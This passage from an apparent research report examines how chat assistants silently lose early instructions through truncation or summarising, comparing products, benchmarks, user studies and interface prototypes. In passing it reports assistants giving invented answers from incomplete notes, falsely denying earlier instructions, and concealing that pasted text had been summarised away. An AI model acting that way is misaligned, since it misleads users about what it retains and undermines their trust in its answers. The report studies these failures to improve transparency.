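| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 85% |

When the note was blank, no model entered the old total, although a number made up to fill the field would still be wrong. An assistant can therefore be candid in conversation and still act on an incorrect memory when it uses a tool, unless the tool gives it a way to decline.

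Asking the assistant to double-check doesn't help if the evidence is gone. When the user asked "are you sure?", the three models Kwon tested always recomputed the correct total from the source-first note but never from the lossy one.

Kwon made the experiment deliberately harsh by planting the errors and writing the notes so that no evidence survived. The effect was milder when the model had made the mistake itself. Kwon also acknowledges that the blank note makes declining easy, because it gives the model nothing to answer from. The experiment tested calculations rather than standing instructions, but compaction can leave a similarly incomplete record of an instruction. A summary that reads "the user wants old files tidied up" gives the model a task without the rule that limited it. With no summary, the model would probably have to ask what the user wanted.

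### Telling "you never said that" from "I no longer have it"

Memory systems can be accurate overall and still give little warning when they fail. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared memory systems for agents and found that 93.9 percent of the most accurate system's errors were specific wrong answers rather than admissions that it didn't know, compared with 62.7 percent for the least accurate system. The most accurate system invented the fewest answers in total, but its users would have had less reason to doubt the ones it did invent.

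Several tests reward models for admitting that they lack information. The *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) includes conversations that discuss a topic without giving the detail that the final question asks for. *MemFail* (2026) asks about a person the model has no information on, and accepts either an admission that it doesn't know or a request for clarification.

These tests encourage a good habit, but in a truncated chat, unlike in the tests, the user may have given the missing detail before the application dropped it. "You never told me that" would then be false, and the model may have no way to tell whether the detail was dropped or never given. "I can't find that in the text I have" is true in both cases, so it is the safer reply to train a model to write.

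An assistant can also falsely deny its own earlier statements. One user kept a record of a conversation in which Perplexity, an AI search assistant, denied giving instructions that it had given. The record includes the transcript but not the model input, so it is unclear whether the application had dropped the earlier reply or the model had received it but failed to use it. A single case also can't show how often this happens.

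An assistant can also report that something is missing when it isn't. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant for recalling personal memories. The assistant reports "that memory is not available" when the stored records don't support an answer. The paper counts refusing to answer when the memory exists and inventing a memory when it doesn't as separate failures. A test of chat assistants would also need to count both failures, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by always claiming to have lost the text.

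### Why a model's account of its own software is weak evidence

In *Truncating warnings*, the thread on Google's developer forum, the user had saved a note asking Gemini to warn them when truncation started, but the note didn't work. Gemini attributed this to an order at the end of the hidden message that announces a summary, "DO NOT ACKNOWLEDGE THIS CHECKPOINT MESSAGE". If this is accurate, the assistant has the information the user wants, but the application's instructions prevent it from sharing it.

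The thread doesn't establish that Gemini's explanation is accurate. It contains one user's copy of one reply, and the only response gives steps for filing a bug report without confirming or denying the explanation. Gemini may have copied real text from its input or made up a plausible story, and the reply would read equally well either way. Gemini also described the instruction at length, so if the instruction is real, Gemini didn't follow it very strictly.

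Stronger evidence would be the same wording from several unrelated conversations, the code that inserts the message, or confirmation from Google. Pi is open source, so anyone can check its notice in the code without asking the model. ChatGPT's remark that it couldn't see the token count is probably true, but it needs the same caution because it is also a model's description of its own software.

### "What was my first rule?"

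Suppose the user of the illustrative chat has reached the 60th question. The application has dropped the first 20 exchanges, including the rule about deleting. In exchange 30, the user also asked for British spelling. The user now asks, "What was my first rule?" The assistant might give any of these answers:

- Invented: "Your first rule was to use British spelling." The model has taken the earliest rule it can see for the first one. The answer is convincing because the user did ask for British spelling.
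- Evasive: "I'm keeping all your preferences in mind." This doesn't answer the question, and it falsely suggests that the rule about deleting is still in force.
- Accurate: "The earliest rule I can see is British spelling, but I no longer have our first 20 exchanges. If you gave me a rule there, please repeat it before I change any files."

To answer accurately, the assistant only needs to know that 20 exchanges are missing from the start of the conversation. Plain truncation doesn't supply that information, but a placeholder would. To repeat the actual rule, the assistant would also need the rule's text, either from a separate list of the user's instructions or from the stored conversation.

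Without a placeholder, the assistant can at best name the earliest rule it can see and say that it can't tell whether earlier messages are missing. The company could prompt this answer by stating in the system instructions that the application sometimes drops old messages. But the assistant would then have to give the same warning in a three-message chat, where nothing has been dropped, and users might learn to ignore it. A placeholder lets the assistant give the warning only when messages are missing.

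In both cases the user has to ask first, and someone who assumes that the rule still holds has no reason to.

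## What deployed assistants tell their users

An honest answer to "What was my first rule?" helps only users who think to ask, so everyone else depends on what the product shows or the vendor publishes. Five features would help them: a published context window size, a meter showing how full the window is, a notice when the application drops or summarises text, a summary that users can read, and a warning when the model has received only part of a file.

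The table compares products on all five. Some of the evidence on ChatGPT comes from AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026). AI Toolbox makes a browser extension that adds a context meter to ChatGPT, so it benefits from telling people that ChatGPT has none. "Unknown" means no source settles the question, and "not checked" marks a gap in the table, so neither should count as a "no".

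| Product | Date of evidence | Window size published | Usage meter | Notice of dropped or summarised text | Readable summary | Partial file reading announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | June to December 2026 | Yes, on the pricing page | No, according to AI Toolbox | A message at the maximum length; one user recalls an earlier warning | Unknown | In Enterprise documentation; on screen unknown |
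| Claude, paid plans | November 2026 | Yes | Unknown | "Organizing its thoughts" | Unknown | For projects, in documentation; on screen unknown |
| Claude, free plan | November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably an error at the limit | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini app | Undated user report | Yes, according to the user | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kagi Assistant | Undated user report | Unknown | Unknown | None, according to the user | Unknown | Unknown |
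| Microsoft Copilot | None | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| DeepSeek | None | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Companion apps | None | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Claude Code | 2026 | Yes | Not checked | Not checked | Yes, according to a user handbook | Not checked |
| Codex | None | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
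| Dartmouth Chat | Undated | Unknown | Yes | Yes, if the user turns it on | Yes, and editable | Unknown |
| Devs.ai | Undated | Unknown | Token statistics with each summary | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

### ChatGPT's window sizes

In April 2024, OpenAI listed four plans on its pricing page, with context windows from 8K to 128K tokens. By September 2026, the published range was 27K to 400K. The size depended on the plan and on whether the user had an instant model, which answers straight away, or a reasoning model, which works through the problem first.

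A user who checked a second OpenAI page could find a different number. AI Toolbox copied the pricing figures below on 9 September 2026. The help figures come from the GPT-5.5 article that OpenAI had online in June.

| Plan | Instant, pricing page | Instant, help article | Reasoning, pricing page | Reasoning, help article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 27K | 16K | Varies | Not listed |
| Go | 54K | Not listed | 256K | 256K |
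| Plus | 54K | 32K | 256K | 256K |
| Business | 54K | 32K | 256K | 256K |
| Pro | 128K | 128K | 400K | 400K |
| Enterprise | 128K | 128K | 256K | 256K |

OpenAI may have enlarged the Plus and Business windows between June and September, but that can't explain the difference for free users, because the pricing page already listed 27K in June. The two figures for the free plan differ by 11,000 tokens, or about 8,000 words, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference on either page. For Enterprise customers, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* listed a third figure in June, giving the reasoning window as 196K rather than 256K.

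By late November, OpenAI had removed the context window sizes from its GPT-5.5 help article, which now covers GPT-6. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* and *ChatGPT Business models and limits* don't list them either. The Business article gives message limits for the Pro models, 15 a month for a Standard seat and 50 a week for a Premium seat. But a customer who opens it to find out why ChatGPT forgot an instruction won't learn how much of a chat it can take in.

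### How much of the window users get

The pricing page also gives a maximum input in pages, and the figures for reasoning models reveal roughly what OpenAI means by a page. According to AI Toolbox, the maximum was 320 pages on most paid plans and 680 on Pro. In June OpenAI put the input share of those same windows at 128K and 272K tokens. Both pairs work out at exactly 400 tokens a page. Applied to the instant models, that gives:

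| Plan | Total window | Maximum input | At 400 tokens a page | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 27K | 12 pages | 4,800 tokens | 18% |
| Go, Plus, Business | 54K | 40 pages | 16,000 tokens | 30% |
| Pro, Enterprise | 128K | 250 pages | 100,000 tokens | 78% |

OpenAI's estimates of page length are inconsistent. Its June 2026 guide, *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, equates 128K tokens with roughly 200 pages, or 640 tokens per page. At that rate, Pro's 250 pages would take 160,000 tokens, more than its context window holds, so 400 tokens per page is the better guess.

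If it is right, a Plus subscriber has twice the total window of a free user but more than three times the room for input. OpenAI leaves unclear whether earlier messages count towards the free plan's 12 pages. If they do, fewer than ten 500-token exchanges would fill those pages.

In the same comparison of plans, OpenAI lists chat history on the free plan as "Unlimited", with a footnote about reasonable use. This presumably means that OpenAI will store any number of conversations, but a free user could easily think that ChatGPT draws on all of them, or at least on all of the current one. OpenAI mentions "limited memory and context" in its summary of the free plan but doesn't explain there what happens to a conversation that exceeds the limit.

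The context window can also change partway through a chat. OpenAI warns that when users reach a limit on reasoning, ChatGPT may continue with another available model. If a Plus subscriber had a 100,000-token conversation with a reasoning model and ChatGPT continued it with an instant one, at least 46,000 tokens would no longer fit at the September sizes. OpenAI's article covers when ChatGPT displays the reset time for a user's allowance, but it doesn't mention any notice about text that no longer fits.

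In the June article, OpenAI also explained that Instant could switch to Thinking automatically for a hard question, but that the 256K window applied only when users selected Thinking themselves. Users who saw ChatGPT start to reason might have wrongly assumed that it now had the larger window.

### What ChatGPT shows in a long chat

The best-documented message appears when a chat reaches its maximum length. A user in the thread *Issue with Conversation Duration Limit* quotes part of it as "you can keep talking by starting a new chat". Another user, a paying customer, complained that the limit had never been a problem until that Monday and was now interrupting complex work.

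The message is hard to miss, but it doesn't explain that a new chat starts without the old conversation, apart from anything ChatGPT has saved to memory or can look up. Users have to copy their instructions into the new chat themselves, and some have had trouble accessing them. In *Error on "The conversation is too long, please start a new one"*, zhchu got a similar message on opening an old chat and then couldn't delete it. In *Can't read past chat anymore*, a user who had hit the limit could no longer read the chat. The person who replied thought that being unable to continue was normal but that a blank screen sounded like a bug. The blank screen hides the only copy of the instructions available to the user.

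The maximum-length message also comes too late to warn of truncation. According to AI Toolbox, when a chat outgrows the context window, ChatGPT either drops the earliest messages without telling the user or ends the conversation. AI Toolbox says the first outcome is the common one but gives no data. A chat can lose the user's first instruction and then continue for a long time before it reaches its maximum length, so a user who has never seen the message can't conclude that the model still has the whole conversation.

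Users may get an earlier warning. In *Chat Limitations AGAIN, aka "This Chat is Nearing Its Limit"*, a thread from around May 2026, a user recalls a pop-up about limited space for messages that advised users to "start a new chat to keep responses accurate, or upgrade for increased memory". The user was quoting from memory, without a screenshot, but other people on Reddit had apparently been discussing the same thing.

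If the recollection is accurate, this is the most useful notice reported from ChatGPT, because it links a chat's length to the quality of the answers while the user can still act. But "increased memory" confuses the context window with saved memory, and the offer to upgrade may lead users to dismiss the whole message as an advertisement.

One of the user's chats triggered the pop-up at 15,873 tokens, close to the 16K that OpenAI's help article gave for free users. But the user doesn't say which plan they had, and mentions getting the pop-up in other chats that were still under 80,000 tokens. The count is also approximate, because the user equates it with 11,905 words. That is exactly the rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token, so at least one of the numbers came from a conversion.

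Other sources contradict the report of a pop-up. AI Toolbox stated in September that ChatGPT showed no warning on any plan as a conversation filled up. LSE's older guidance also says that ChatGPT never alerts users. OpenAI may have tested the pop-up on some users and withdrawn it, or AI Toolbox may have missed it, but in either case users can't rely on seeing it.

OpenAI's *Troubleshooting ChatGPT error messages* recommends starting a new chat as one fix for a long conversation that has become slow or stuck. A user whose long chat still responds quickly but has lost earlier details wouldn't think to look there.

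### Why an added meter can mislead

AI Toolbox's extension counts the tokens in the open conversation and shows them as a percentage of the context window that the user's plan allows for the current model. The percentage appears in green below 70 percent, amber from 70 and red from 95. AI Toolbox says that the count is an estimate and that the extension can't see system instructions or tool results, which also take up space in the window.

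This omission could make the meter badly wrong for free users, who have the least room. If the conversation gets only about 4,800 tokens of a 27,000-token window, the meter would still be green, at 18 percent, when that space ran out. It would not turn amber until 18,900 tokens, almost four times the space available. On Pro, the same calculation gives 78 percent, so the meter would turn amber before anything was lost.

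Percy Chat's built-in meter has a similar fault on the free plan. An outside extension can only estimate how much of the conversation the product sends to the model. OpenAI's application assembles the model input, so OpenAI could build a meter that measures this without estimating.

### Claude carries on where it used to stop

When LSE wrote its guidance, Claude's interface stopped a conversation before it reached the context limit. LSE thought this could frustrate people but prevented confusion about lost text. On paid plans with code execution switched on, Claude now summarises earlier messages as a conversation approaches the limit, which Anthropic says lets chats continue "indefinitely in most cases".

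This is more convenient, but it replaces an obvious failure with one that is easy to miss. The promise covers only how long users can keep typing, not how much of what they typed will still influence the answers. Anthropic warns developers that a similar summarising tool is a poor fit for tasks needing exact recall of early details. The article for chat users has no such warning, although it mentions that long conversations with summaries use up more of their allowance.

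The "organizing its thoughts" indicator is too vague to tell users any of this. "Claude has summarised your earlier messages" would be about as short and much clearer. The article doesn't describe any way for users to read the summary, so even those who understood the message might not be able to check whether the summary includes the rule about deleting.

Anthropic also writes that it preserves the full chat history "so Claude can reference it". This could be an important safeguard if Claude can search the original messages, because a user could then ask it to find the first rule and quote it exactly. But something would have to prompt Claude to search, and Anthropic doesn't explain when Claude consults the history or whether users can tell that it has.

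Most Claude users will never trigger a summary of earlier messages. In November 2026, Anthropic listed context windows of a million tokens in chat for its newest models and 500,000 for several older ones. At 500 tokens an exchange, the smaller window holds about 1,000 exchanges. Users who attach long documents or connect many tools will reach the limit sooner.

Anthropic's figures also show why a model's context window doesn't tell users when a product will shorten their conversation. Claude Opus 4.8 has a 500,000-token window in ordinary chat and a million-token window in Claude Code. In Claude Cowork, Claude Sonnet 5 has a million-token window, but Anthropic notes that the product compacts the conversation at 500,000 tokens. This is the most precise disclosure in the article because it gives the point at which the loss begins. For ordinary chat, Anthropic writes only that summarising starts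 when a conversation "approaches" the limit.

### What free users of Claude see

Anthropic's article on window sizes covers only paid plans, so it doesn't describe what happens in a long free chat. Anthropic describes automatic summaries only for paid plans with code execution, so free users, and paying users who have switched code execution off, presumably get a length error instead. Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages* gives its wording as "Your message will exceed the length limit for this chat." The error suggests attaching fewer or smaller files, or starting a new conversation.

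If so, free users get a clearer signal than many paying users. When Claude refuses their message, they know something has gone wrong. A paying user might also switch between these behaviours without realising it, because the code execution setting has no obvious connection with how Claude handles an old conversation.

Anthropic could explain the error better. It attributes the problem to a message that is too long, but in a nearly full chat even a very short message could exceed the limit, and shortening it would hardly help. Starting a new conversation would help if the user carried over the old instructions.

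Claude tells users far more about their weekly usage limit. As they approach it, they may see "You've used X% of your weekly limit", and when they reach it, Claude gives the day and time it will reset. A product that can show this could show a similar percentage for the context window, so technical difficulty is unlikely to be why companies leave it out. Their other reasons include cost and competition.

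### Files that upload whole and arrive in part

A successful upload doesn't mean that the model has the whole file. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, a text document can contain up to 2 million tokens, which is five times the largest context window on ChatGPT's September price list and 74 times the free plan's. A file that long wouldn't fit in the context window of any model on those plans. The article doesn't mention this, and it suggests asking for summaries and comparisons of documents without any caution about their length.

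OpenAI is more careful about audio. It warns that users can sometimes attach a recording even when ChatGPT can't transcribe it, and that transcribing long recordings may time out. Users with long text files need a similar warning.

OpenAI did give enterprise customers a detailed explanation in its June guide to file uploads. The context window is 128K tokens, of which uploaded documents can fill up to 110K. If a single document is longer than that, ChatGPT puts the first 110K tokens into the model input. The rest goes only into a search index, from which ChatGPT retrieves passages that seem relevant to each question.

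When a 300,000-token set of contracts is in one file, the model has the first 37 percent in view and has to search for anything in the rest. In June, OpenAI's GPT-series models ran one search per question, and its o-series reasoning models typically ran two or three. Searching works well for "What is the notice period?" but badly for "Summarise all the contracts", because no single search will return everything important in the remaining 190,000 tokens. OpenAI acknowledges that its approach can work poorly for summaries of very large documents and comparisons between several large files.

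With several files, ChatGPT first divides 55K tokens equally among them. It then shares out another 55K in proportion to the text remaining in each. Suppose a user uploads a report of 150,000 tokens and another of 50,000:

| | Longer report | Shorter report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Equal share | 27,500 | 27,500 |
| Text remaining | 122,500 | 22,500 |
| Proportional share | 46,500 | 8,500 |
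| Total in view | 74,000 (49%) | 36,000 (72%) |

If the user asks which report discusses safety more thoroughly, the model compares half of the longer report with nearly three quarters of the shorter one. Its answer could favour the shorter report simply because the model had access to a larger share of it. The user would see both files attached to the chat and have no reason to suspect that the comparison was uneven.

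A large file can also leave little room for the conversation. When documents take up 110K tokens of a 128K window, only 18K remain for system instructions, earlier messages and the answer. OpenAI doesn't explain what ChatGPT drops if the chat outgrows that space, but an early instruction meant to apply throughout the chat is a likely candidate.

As a safeguard, OpenAI suggests having ChatGPT quote the exact passage behind each answer, with its section number, which is good advice because the user can check the quotation. The sample instructions also tell the model to reply "No information found" if the answer isn't in the document. That reply is too strong when the model has only part of the file, because the answer may be in a section the search missed. "I didn't find it in the parts I could see" would be accurate.

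The guide describes no on-screen notice, although ChatGPT's application must calculate where to split the file. It could display a message such as "ChatGPT has the first 37 percent of this file and can search the rest" without any new information. Anthropic tells Claude's users that projects load only relevant content into the context window. That is a fair general description, but users can't learn from it which parts of which file Claude had when it wrote a particular answer.

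### Complaints about Gemini and Kagi Assistant

Users sometimes find out about shortened conversations by comparing products. In *1M Token Context?*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes months of long role-play sessions in the Gemini app. The user reports that the model began losing track of the story at around 150,000 to 200,000 tokens, a fifth or less of the million-token window that Google promotes, and forgot entire story arcs. In Google AI Studio, a separate Google tool that displays token use, the user reports going past 500,000 tokens with the model still able to quote phrases from the beginning.

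If the only problem were that the model used long text poorly, it should have had the same trouble in AI Studio. An app that sent the model less than the full conversation would produce the pattern the user describes, and an app that used a different version of the model or added its own instructions might too. The user doesn't report running the same conversation in both products, which would have been a better test, and the figures for the app are probably estimates.

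The user asked Google whether the full context window was available in the app, and why it hadn't clearly explained any "optimization". Another thread on the same forum describes a hidden message in Gemini that marks a summary. Such a message would fit the complaint, but the description came from the model's own output.

A user of Kagi Assistant, a chat product from the search company Kagi, similarly found that when they pasted in documents and email threads, the assistant kept the general topic but got specific details wrong. The user had worked with the same family of models through Google's developer interface at up to 200,000 tokens without trouble. They had read on Discord that Kagi began summarising at around 32,000 tokens, which these chats often reached within three messages.

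The user then asked whether the assistant still had the pasted text, and it reluctantly admitted that it didn't. The user thought Kagi's instructions to avoid repetition and maintain continuity had discouraged the assistant from asking for the text again or revealing that a summary had replaced it. This is one user's interpretation, but it is plausible, because a model following those instructions literally would try to make the conversation feel unbroken.

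Someone had evidently begun to look into the complaint, since the user was answering their questions. The user now accepted that summaries might suit people who keep one chat going indefinitely, but still wanted Kagi to document the behaviour and let users turn it off. Kagi could do both and keep summaries. A user who knows about a 32,000-token threshold can paste less text, or use another product for a job that depends on details.

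### Products that mark what the model no longer has in full

Some products already provide what these users wanted. Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction* describes the controls in Dartmouth Chat. Hovering over an icon on any reply shows how much of the context window is in use and a button to compact the conversation immediately. Users can also choose when automatic compaction starts. With a 128,000-token window and a setting of 75 percent, it starts at 96,000 tokens.

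After compaction, an optional overlay greys out the messages that the summary covers. A divider separates them from the recent messages that the model still receives word for word. Clicking the divider opens the summary, which the user can edit and save, or copy into a new chat.

In the illustrative chat, the user would see "do not delete anything until I confirm" in grey at the top of the screen. They could open the summary, find only "the user wants old files tidied up", and add the missing rule before the assistant changed any files. The greying shows whether a particular message still reaches the model in its original form, which a token count can't show.

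Users still have to look for these signs, since the meter appears only when they hover over it and the greyed text is easy to miss far above the message box in a long chat. An edit that restores a lost rule may not last either. Dartmouth explains that a second summary builds on the first, so the summariser could drop the rule again the next time it runs. The summariser is told to keep the user's preferences and constraints, but similar instructions have often failed in tests.

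Compaction is also off by default, so users have to know about the problem before they turn on the feature that would reveal it. When compaction fails, the chat continues with its full history, which may bring it to the model's limit sooner. Dartmouth discloses these weaknesses and says that its token counts are estimates for some models.

The Devs.ai help page *chat history compression* describes a "Chat history summarized" note that appears in the chat itself, so users don't have to switch anything on or hover over an icon to see it. The expanded note includes the summary and some token statistics.

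The help page is less carefully worded than the interface. It promises long conversations "without losing important context", but any summariser may omit something important. Users who believed the promise would have little reason to expand the note and check the summary, though those who do can compare it with the transcript above.

Coding tools give users some of the same control. Claude Code's users can read its summaries and check the result against their files, but someone who told a chat assistant about a nut allergy can't do this.

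## What users believe, and which interfaces correct them

Researchers have studied what people think an assistant remembers between chats. They have paid much less attention to what people think happens to the early part of a long chat, so most evidence on beliefs about truncation and compaction is indirect.

### Asking for a memory that isn't there

WildChat, the collection of real conversations that Wang and colleagues drew on for their chat histories, is a good place to look for mistaken beliefs. The service behind it ran on OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. It had no memory between conversations, no web access and no way to run code, so it couldn't recall an earlier chat if a user asked it to.

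*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) draws on 11,429 English conversations about Python programming. Language models flagged conversations with likely misconceptions, and the researchers checked these by hand and kept 754 for analysis. In 450 of those, the user seemed to assume the assistant had an ability it lacked, most often the ability to open a web page.

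Only eight of the 450 involved memory of another session. One user asked the assistant to repeat a system message from earlier and learned that each interaction was "stateless". Another said their laptop had died during a conversation about physics, and the assistant asked whether they wanted to continue it.

Eight is a minimum count and doesn't show how common the belief is. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that beliefs about the context window probably leave few traces in chat logs. A user who assumes the model still has the first message carries on without saying so.

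Five users typed "clear" or something similar, apparently to wipe the conversation. The assistant never told them that no such command existed, and once replied "Understood!" The logs don't show whether these users thought the command had worked. If they did, they believed the model had lost text that was still on the screen. People can apparently imagine that the model no longer has text they can still see, at least when they have asked for it to be cleared.

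The assistant often failed to correct its users. O'Brien and colleagues found an explicit refusal in 138 of the 450 conversations, although their count misses indirect admissions. The assistant explicitly refused in 63 percent of conversations where people wanted a picture and 25 percent where they expected it to read something online. This may be because a text-only model can invent a summary of a web page much more easily than fake a picture.

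Users may have learned from the refusals. Judging by IP addresses, none of the users who asked for a picture did so again in another conversation, while 18 percent of those who expected web access made the same mistake again. This is only suggestive, because some users who were refused may have left. Truncation is more like the web access case, because the reply can look fine and the user sees no failure to learn from.

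### Four ideas of what memory is

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory feature. They found four views:

- Memory lasts for one conversation and resets when the user opens another.
- Memory is a kind of further training, so what people type becomes part of the model.
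- Memory comes from active processing, in which the assistant accumulates, summarises or selects information.
- Memory is a mystery. One participant said, "I don't know how it works."

The researchers don't report how many people held each view, and such a small, young and well-educated group can't represent users in general.

The first view matters most for long chats. Someone who thinks that memory lasts exactly as long as the conversation will repeat an allergy in a new chat but see no need to repeat it later in the same one. The third view is closest to the truth. One participant described the dialogue piling up in each new question, which is nearly how an application builds the model input. As Zhang, Ma and colleagues describe them, none of the four views allows for the model losing the start of a conversation while the user is still in it.

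*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a paper on health privacy in ChatGPT, states that most users wrongly assume that what they disclose stays within one chat. Some of the people in WildChat made the opposite mistake, expecting the assistant to remember more between chats than it did. Which belief is correct depends on the product and its settings, so users can't safely assume that what they learned from one assistant applies to another.

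### How people keep long projects going

Few of these studies follow anyone through a conversation long enough for the model to lose part of it. Çögenli (2026), in *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects*, used a record that may come close. Over five sessions and 843 turns, a founder without technical training developed a mobile app with an AI assistant. The work included restoring continuity and using project materials kept outside the chat.

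Çögenli analysed this record twice, once with Claude and once with ChatGPT, each time starting by asking how the user kept the work going despite the assistant's context limits. Both analyses shifted from whether the assistant could recall things to whether the work so far was usable. The one with Claude described the user's effort as "continuity labour". The paper covers a single project and is mainly about how research questions diverge, so it can't show how common such effort is or which methods work.

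Çögenli excluded a third analysis, done with Gemini, because even after a restart it did not meet the requirements for equivalent input and auditable processing of the full record. Most people who give an assistant a long document don't check whether it processed all of it.

For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents on several projects. To start a new session, five either used a handover tool or explained the background again. Seven asked the agent to repeat back what it remembered, but had no independent way to check whether the answer was complete. Ten usually looked at the agent's memory only after something had gone wrong. The developers also forgot some agreements themselves after days away from a project, so they might not notice when the agent had lost one.

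### Why a lost instruction looks like carelessness

In much familiar software, the program works with everything the screen shows. A word processor doesn't leave out the first two pages of a document because they are old. A chat also works this way at first, because the model usually receives all of a short conversation, so early experience confirms the user's belief that the model has everything on the screen. The screen may look the same when the model no longer receives the whole conversation.

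Suppose the assistant then suggests an almond cake. The user scrolls up and finds "no nuts" in the first message. Either the model didn't receive that message this time, or it received it and failed to use it. Seeing the message on screen seems to rule out the first explanation, and an apology from the assistant would seem to confirm the second. A developer in the MemoSync interviews had asked an agent why it hadn't followed a rule. It "just said sorry, I'll fix it", then repeated the mistake. The developer couldn't tell whether the agent still had the rule.

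None of these studies covers whom users blame for a truncated instruction, but research on other failures gives some hints. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites work by Rapp and colleagues in which people with computing experience treated a nonsensical answer as an error, while novices saw it as the model's own act. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review limited to children, reports that they explain a chatbot's glitches by its physical or psychological state.

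Adults don't always hold only the assistant responsible. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, many participants distinguished between the code, the programmers and other stakeholders when they assigned responsibility. But users would need some sign that the application had removed an instruction before they could blame it for the loss.

Users who misjudge why the model broke a rule may choose a correction that doesn't work. If the model no longer has the message containing the rule, a follow-up has to repeat the rule ("no nuts, she's allergic") rather than refer to it ("read my first message again"). Repeating the rule also works if the model still has the message. Of the 17 participants in *Mutable Transcripts*, 16 said they normally correct an earlier input with a follow-up message, and 12 said they copy the old prompt, change it and send it again. Resending the prompt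 would restore a lost rule even if the user didn't know it was missing.

### Memory Sandbox: seeing what the model sees

Huang, Gutierrez and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Sandbox*, tried to remove the mismatch between what the user sees on screen and what the model receives. In their prototype, which uses GPT-3.5 Turbo, the user can edit, delete or move each piece of the conversation, or hide it from the model. Hidden pieces turn grey. The user can also have the model summarise several pieces, correct the summary, and click on it to see the originals.

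With this design, a parent planning meals could see that the allergy message was grey and switch it back on, or drag it next to the latest question. They could also make room by hiding a long discussion of breakfast.

Huang and colleagues left user studies to future work, so the paper has no evidence that people would manage their chats this way or do it well. They also don't explain what happens when the visible pieces no longer fit in the context window. The application would then have to hide something itself or ask the user to choose. A user might accept that work when writing a long report, but probably not when looking for dinner ideas.

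### Mutable Transcripts: rewriting the record

The prototype in *Mutable Transcripts* addresses a different problem, that of old text the user no longer wants. A user who asks about Ireland's economy but means Iceland's would normally add a correction, and the mistake and the correction would both stay in the model input. In the prototype, the user instead switches to "Edit History" and describes the change. Gemini 2.5 then rewrites the whole conversation, and the new version replaces the old one on screen and in the model input.

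The 17 participants, 15 of them technology professionals, did three short scripted tasks with and without this feature. They rated the editable version better on all five questions, including how clear the current constraints were and how easy it was to make corrections. In three sample conversations, editing reduced the average length from 581 tokens to 238.

Participants also became more confident that the chatbot would follow their updated constraints in a long conversation. But nobody in the study had a long conversation, so it did not test whether that confidence was justified. An interface that makes people more confident without making the assistant more reliable could do harm.

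This approach could help with context loss, because a shorter conversation takes longer to outgrow the window and a parent could apply the allergy to the whole chat with one request. However, the model rewrites the record, so it could drop or change a rule as a summariser can, and the original wording would disappear from the screen too. After ordinary truncation, the user can still scroll up and find it. Several participants worried about losing original information, and comments included requests for a version history or a view of what had changed.

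### MemoSync and OnGoal: showing whether a rule took effect

MemoSync shows developers a coding agent's memory at each stage of the work. Before the agent starts, the developer approves new memory entries and sees which entries the agent will use for the request, and why. As the agent works, it cites the entries it is relying on, and the developer can stop it if a citation looks wrong. Afterwards, an audit marks each entry as followed, violated, not applicable or without visible effect. It can catch violations that the agent didn't report.

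Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this with 132 people, 44 in each of three groups. One group used MemoSync, another had automatic memory, and the third shared an editable text file with the agent. Each person directed the agent through four sessions of work on two web applications.

| Average result | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score, as a share of the maximum | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
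| How well the stored text matched what the person wanted | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| How accurately the person judged what the agent had stored | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
| Times the person inspected memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Times the person approved or changed memory | 25.3 | Under 1 | Under 1 |

MemoSync users were also better at judging whether a remembered rule had shaped the finished work. On a five-point scale, their estimates were off by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.42 for users of automatic memory and 0.38 for users of the shared file. They did not report a higher workload than the others, even though they took far more actions, many of which the system prompted.

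People in the shared-file group could read and edit everything in the file, yet they had the least accurate idea of what the agent had stored, which suggests that a readable summary is not enough. Zhang, Li and colleagues think these users lost track as the file grew. One developer who later tried MemoSync had previously kept a file of more than 2,000 lines, which was almost impossible to review in full.

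The experiment can't show how much of the higher task score came from users being better informed. MemoSync also selected memory entries for each request, which may have helped the agent directly, and its advantage was already present in the first session. All participants had experience with AI coding tools, and the study didn't test notices of truncation or compaction.

Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One returned from writing a paper to find that the audit had flagged a broken rule, and said they would have missed it before. Six of the nine let the agent run for longer stretches in the second half of their activity. That is a good result if the audit catches the errors that matter, but the study didn't measure how many it missed. Participants also wanted fewer confirmations, particularly for simple instructions and preferences they had already stated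 clearly.

*OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a design closer to ordinary chat. A language model picks out the user's goals from their messages, and the interface shows whether each reply meets them. In a 20-person study of a writing task, OnGoal users spent less time and effort than users of a plain chat interface, and they tried new ways of prompting when the model misunderstood them.

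Checks like these work whatever the cause of the problem. If a recipe contains almonds, an audit can flag the conflict whether the application dropped the user's allergy, a summary omitted it, or the model failed to use it. But the checker still needs to have the rule, and it can make mistakes.

### Whether warnings change what people do

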